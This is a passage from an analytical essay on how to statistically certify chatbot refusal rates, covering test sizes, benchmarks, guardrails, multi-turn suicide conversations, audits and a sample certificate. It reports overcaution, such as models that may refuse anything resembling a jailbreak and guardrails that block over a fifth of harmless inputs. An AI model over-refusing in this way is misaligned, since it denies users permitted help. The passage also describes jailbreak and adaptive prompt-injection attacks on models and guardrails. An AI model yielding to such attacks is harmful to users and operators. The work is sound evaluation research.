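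Even a very good chatbot would usually fail a certification that allows no failures. If the true failure rate is 0.01% in every class, a tenth of the limit, the chatbot has a 2.7% chance of passing all 36,000 tests. A developer can allow a few failures in each class and run more tests to make up for them.

| Failures allowed in each class | Tests in each class | Total tests | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.01% |
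|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 36,000 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 57,000 | 35% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 75,600 | 73% |
| 3 | 7,760 | 93,120 | 91% |

All four designs support the same limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence, so the extra tests protect the developer from an undeserved failure. The developer must choose the allowance before testing.

Labelling may cost more than generating the replies. If a person takes two minutes to label each one, 93,120 replies take about 3,100 hours. An automated judge could label most of the replies, but the limit would then have to allow for the failures it misses.

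These numbers also hold only if requests within each class resemble the test prompts. If some kinds of request could become ten times as common within their class, a limit of 0.1% would require 30,000 tests per class without a failure, or 360,000 in all. A developer who can't run that many could run the smaller test and publish a limit of 1% on the failure rate under such changes.

### How close AILuminate comes

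AILuminate already gives its top grade, Excellent, to systems that break the rules in at most 0.1% of their replies. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an official test of 12,000 secret prompts, with 1,000 in each class, so a system can fail up to 12 times and still get the grade.

This threshold applies to the observed rate and includes no margin for chance. With 12 failures in 12,000 tests, the 95% upper limit is 0.16%. To support a limit of 0.1% for an equal mix of the classes, a system could fail at most six tests. All 12 failures could also fall in one class, giving that class an observed failure rate of 1.2%. Even with no failures, the test would support a limit of only 0.3% for an unknown mix, because each class has 1,000 prompts and a 0.1% limit requires 3,000.

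The benchmark is better suited to a certificate than most in one respect, because MLCommons drew the official prompts, along with a practice set of the same size, at random from a larger pool, so the results apply to the whole pool. Three suppliers wrote the pool's prompts to order, and some are variants of one another. The suppliers had to hand over any templates they used, so MLCommons could check how far the prompts depend on one another.

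Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the pool differs from real use. The prompts are written for the test because recording real ones would be almost impossible, given users' privacy and the nature of the requests. Each test is a single message and reply. The imagined users are either naive or know a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. They write that an expert who adapted to a particular model would get a "substantially higher unsafe rate".

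Errors by the automated judge were also the largest source of uncertainty they observed. They designed it to miss few failures, so it raises many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 0.2% of acceptable replies, even a perfect chatbot would not be expected to reach the top grade. But a chatbot that refused every request should do well, because the score counts only unsafe replies.

No system has received the top grade in MLCommons' published results for its first English tests. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 15 systems from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and the best four received Very Good, the second-highest grade. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* covers 39 unnamed systems, three of which received Very Good. When the testers added jailbreaks to the prompts, 35 of the 39 received a lower grade.

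The newest results, from October 2026, cover eight models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Maple and colleagues used 264 harmful requests in 11 of the 12 classes, first as written and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. The average unsafe rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. These rates come from an unusual set of requests, which the researchers chose partly by how several models had responded to them. They also found that the judges tended to label safe replies as unsafe.

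Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe replies when attacked than when not. They may have resisted the attacks, misunderstood the rewritten requests, or learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. In the last case, they would also wrongly refuse some harmless requests, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

The top grade requires a failure rate of at most 0.1%. A system tested on 264 unaltered requests can meet that only by having no failures, and even then the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be 1.1%. For a single class, with 24 requests, the limit would be 12%. The study was meant to develop a method for testing jailbreaks, and Maple and colleagues plan a further version with wider coverage and smaller margins of error.

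### Guardrails with a certified miss rate

Some developers add a guardrail, a separate model that can block a message or a reply. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* gives two methods for choosing a guardrail's instructions while limiting the share of attacks it misses. Both are designed to let through as many harmless inputs as possible within that limit. A refusal certificate uses the same two error rates, the share of attacks missed and the share of harmless inputs blocked.

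The first method writes 20 sets of instructions using training examples. It then applies risk control to all 20, using separate labelled attacks and an overall confidence of 90%. From the sets that pass, it picks the one that lets through the most harmless inputs. To certify a miss rate of at most 10%, a set needs to catch 51 attacks out of 51. For 0.1%, it would need to catch about 5,300 out of 5,300.

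If none of the 20 is good enough, the first method certifies nothing, which happened in four of the 12 prompt-injection settings. The second method rewrites the instructions in rounds, using earlier results. Repeatedly checking new instructions against the same attacks would normally make the limit unreliable, so the method reveals as little as possible about the certification attacks, usually only whether a limit calculated from the training data was cautious enough. It also assigns part of the error probability to each check. This method found certifiable instructions in all 12 settings.

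The next table shows its results with GPT-5.4 mini as the guardrail, on a dataset of documents in which attackers had hidden instructions.

| Certified limit on missed attacks | Attacks missed in the final test | Harmless inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None (original instructions) | 38% | 93% |
| 30% | 18% | 89% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% |
| 10% | 1% | 78% |

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* therefore shows that a certificate can limit missed attacks while the rate of blocked harmless inputs is still reported. Its limits are still 100 to 300 times as high as 0.1%, and they hold at 90% confidence instead of 95%. In this example, meeting even the 10% limit meant blocking more than a fifth of harmless inputs, which would be hard to accept in a public chatbot.

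### Long conversations

A certificate based on single messages can miss failures that appear only later in a conversation. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) studies this in 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed thoughts of suicide, then declined up to ten suggestions to seek outside help before changing the subject.

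In 99.7% of the conversations, the first reply suggested outside help, such as a crisis line, so a test of first replies alone would have found almost no difference between the chatbots. The differences were very large once the user began to decline help. The table shows three of the chatbots, and its last two columns cover replies to a user who had declined help.

| Chatbot | Average number of refusals (out of 10) before it stopped suggesting help | Replies urging outside help | Replies asking about the user's safety |
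|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.94 | 99.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.17 | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.01 | 2.6% | 100% |

A certificate would favour Gemini 3.7 Flash if it counted every missing referral as a failure, and Claude Opus 5.5 if it counted missing safety questions. Nepal and colleagues say it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. They found it hard to justify dropping the subject after one refusal, but merely repeating the advice was also inadequate. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. Clinicians would have to agree on a standard before anyone could certify that a chatbot meets it.

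The statistics are also harder, because each conversation counts as only one test. Nepal and colleagues held 150 conversations with each chatbot, ten for each of 15 opening messages. If a chatbot had no failures, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be 2.0% for an equal mix of those 15 openings. If the openings were a random sample of what people might write, the limit for everything people might write could be as high as 18%, because only 15 of the tests would be sure to be independent.

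Conversations in the study averaged about 16 replies, so 3,000 conversations in a single class would produce about 49,000 replies to judge. The conversations would also need a more varied source of users than a script that declines help in the same words each time.

The study also suggests that a certificate for one version of a model should not carry over to the next. Nepal and colleagues compared five pairs of consecutive versions, and the newer one stopped suggesting help sooner in all five. In the two pairs from OpenAI, average persistence fell by about half. The study tested the chatbots without a system prompt, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

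### Users who adapt

An adaptive user tries to make the chatbot fail by changing a request in response to its replies. No density-ratio limit covers such users, because a density ratio compares two fixed distributions, and an adaptive user's distribution depends on where the chatbot fails.

Suppose only one wording of a request gets past the chatbot's refusals, and the test would draw it once in a trillion prompts. A user who finds that wording and puts it in one of every ten messages makes it 100 billion times as common as it was in the test. If the chatbot had a different weakness, the same user would use a different text. Assuming in advance that no text will become more than 10 or 100 times as common therefore amounts to assuming that the user's search will fail.

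Even a user who learns nothing from the replies may get past a chatbot's refusals with enough attempts, but learning makes this much faster. Ghosh and colleagues report a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval, in which a program adapted its prompts to the target model and raised the prompts' success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

If adaptive users send a small share of traffic, the developer can assume they always succeed and still get a useful limit on the failure rate per message, but not necessarily on the rate per harmful request. If they send 0.01% of all messages, the per-message limit rises by about 0.01 percentage points. But when only 0.1% of messages are harmful requests, those users send a tenth of the harmful requests, and the limit on the failure rate per harmful request rises from 0.1% to 10.1%.

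A developer can certify resistance to a particular attack program. The tester fixes the program, limits each attack to, say, 100 messages, and counts each complete attack as one test. If 3,000 attacks all fail, which takes 300,000 messages, the program's success rate is below 0.1% for targets like those in the test. Someone with a better program could still succeed every time. PRISM Eval found that techniques that worked on one system were often less effective on others, so the test program should at least adapt to the chatbot being tested.

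The guardrail experiment shows how such a test can distinguish between systems. GPT-4o mini served as the guardrail, and attackers could try up to 100 variations of each attack. Instructions from an ordinary optimiser let through 80% of the attacks, while those certified for a miss rate of 10% let through at most 7%. However, the certified instructions allowed only 58% of harmless inputs in the main test, so they stopped attacks partly by blocking many inputs overall.

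Bounds that hold for every prompt cover adaptive users, but so far each bound applies to only one exact reply. According to a draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 22989 quoted by MLCommons, jailbreaks "cannot be completely prevented", although developers can reduce how often they happen and how much harm they do. A refusal certificate should therefore explicitly exclude adaptive users and report tests of attack programs separately.

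### The case for certification and the case against

The case for a certificate comes from safety engineering. Regulators there accept systems that nobody has proved safe for every input, as they did at Sizewell B, and recommend statistical tests as part of the evidence. A refusal certificate would let outsiders check a developer's claim. Kaur's review found that developers often publish too little for outsiders to do this now.

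A chatbot is harder to certify than a reactor, partly because some users deliberately look for cases its developers missed. Chatbots also change quickly. Six of the 17 in the suicide study by Nepal and colleagues were released during the month the study was run. These differences rule out a general certificate that a chatbot is safe, but a narrow one is still possible for a single version and for people who ask directly, as long as the developer can say where the test prompts came from.

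Opponents can also argue that a narrow certificate would do harm. Buyers would read "certified" as "safe", even though the certificate excludes the people most likely to cause a disaster, and developers would train their models to pass. The last worry is realistic enough that Ghosh and colleagues keep AILuminate's official prompts and the makeup of its judge secret. They also warn that no evaluation can guarantee safety.

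Buyers will rely on test results whether or not anyone calls them a certificate. MLCommons (2026) has announced a "risk label" that will condense its benchmark results for managers and purchasing departments. A label that lists the population it covers, its exclusions and its expiry date should mislead fewer people than a grade alone. Keeping the prompts secret makes it harder to pass by memorising the test, and limiting wrongful refusals makes it harder to pass by refusing too much. People could still misread the label, which is a good reason to print the exclusions next to the number.

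### What audit rules ask for

Existing rules mostly concern procedures. MLCommons notes that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, does not specify what measurements would show that a model's risk is acceptable. Guidelines from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tell auditors to confirm that AI developers have independent audits at least once a year and that the audits cover major changes, such as a new model architecture.

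Two recent American measures will increase the number of audits. Illinois SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters's "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026). A duty to hire an auditor does not in itself set a maximum failure rate, but the Accord's minimum standards for internal controls, due by January 31, 2027, could in principle include one.

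Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Nepal and colleagues note that neither laws nor current evaluation frameworks specify what should happen if the user declines. A chatbot could therefore comply with California's rule even if it dropped the subject right after making the referral.

### Wording a certificate

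A defensible certificate for a chatbot, here called version 4.1, might read as follows:

> The assessor tested version 4.1 through ordinary accounts, with the system prompt and filters that customers receive. For each of 12 classes of harmful request, the assessor drew 7,760 requests at random from a pool that the developer had not seen. People labelled every reply under a published standard and found no more than three failures in any class. With 95% confidence, version 4.1 fails on at most 0.1% of harmful requests, whatever the mix of classes, if requests within each class follow the same distribution as the pool. The limit rises to 1% if some kinds of request within a class are up to ten times as common as in the pool. Version 4.1 wrongly refuses at most 1% of ordinary harmless requests, and at most 10% of harmless requests on the subject of any class. This certificate covers only the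 first message of a conversation, in English and without attached files. It does not cover the use of tools, or people who change their requests in response to the chatbot's replies. The certificate expires after six months, or as soon as the developer changes the model, its system prompt, its filters or the way it chooses words. The assessor will withdraw it if a monthly check finds nine or more failures in 3,000 harmful requests from real users.

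The certificate names the filters because they can change the result. In the published AILuminate grades, Mistral Large was graded Fair on its own and Good with a filter on its replies. The certificate expires after six months, a period chosen by judgement, because the test can't measure gradual changes in what people ask within a class.

The threshold of nine failures balances the risk of false alarms against the risk of missing a rise in the failure rate. If the true failure rate is exactly 0.1%, a month's sample contains three failures on average, and the chance that at least one of 12 monthly samples reaches nine is about 4.5%. If the rate rises to 0.5%, a single sample has a 96% chance of reaching nine.

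Finding 3,000 harmful requests is harder than judging the replies. At 0.1% of traffic, they are scattered among 3 million messages, so the company would need a classifier to pick them out. A disguised request might get past both the classifier and the chatbot, and the check would then miss the kind of failure it is meant to find. The company should therefore also have people read a random sample of the messages the classifier did not flag. If the classifier misses a tenth of harmful requests, a sample of 30,000 unflagged messages would contain about three.

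The check would also need access to users' messages, which some privacy settings prevent, so the company should report what share of traffic it could not examine. In *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (March 2026), NIST cited a growing need to monitor AI in real use.

Adaptive users, whom the certificate doesn't cover, will still send some of the harmful requests in the monthly sample. A jailbreak that spread on a forum could push the count of failures past nine even if the chatbot still met its limit for everyone else. The assessor should withdraw the certificate anyway, because they can't tell from one month's count which kind of user caused the failures.
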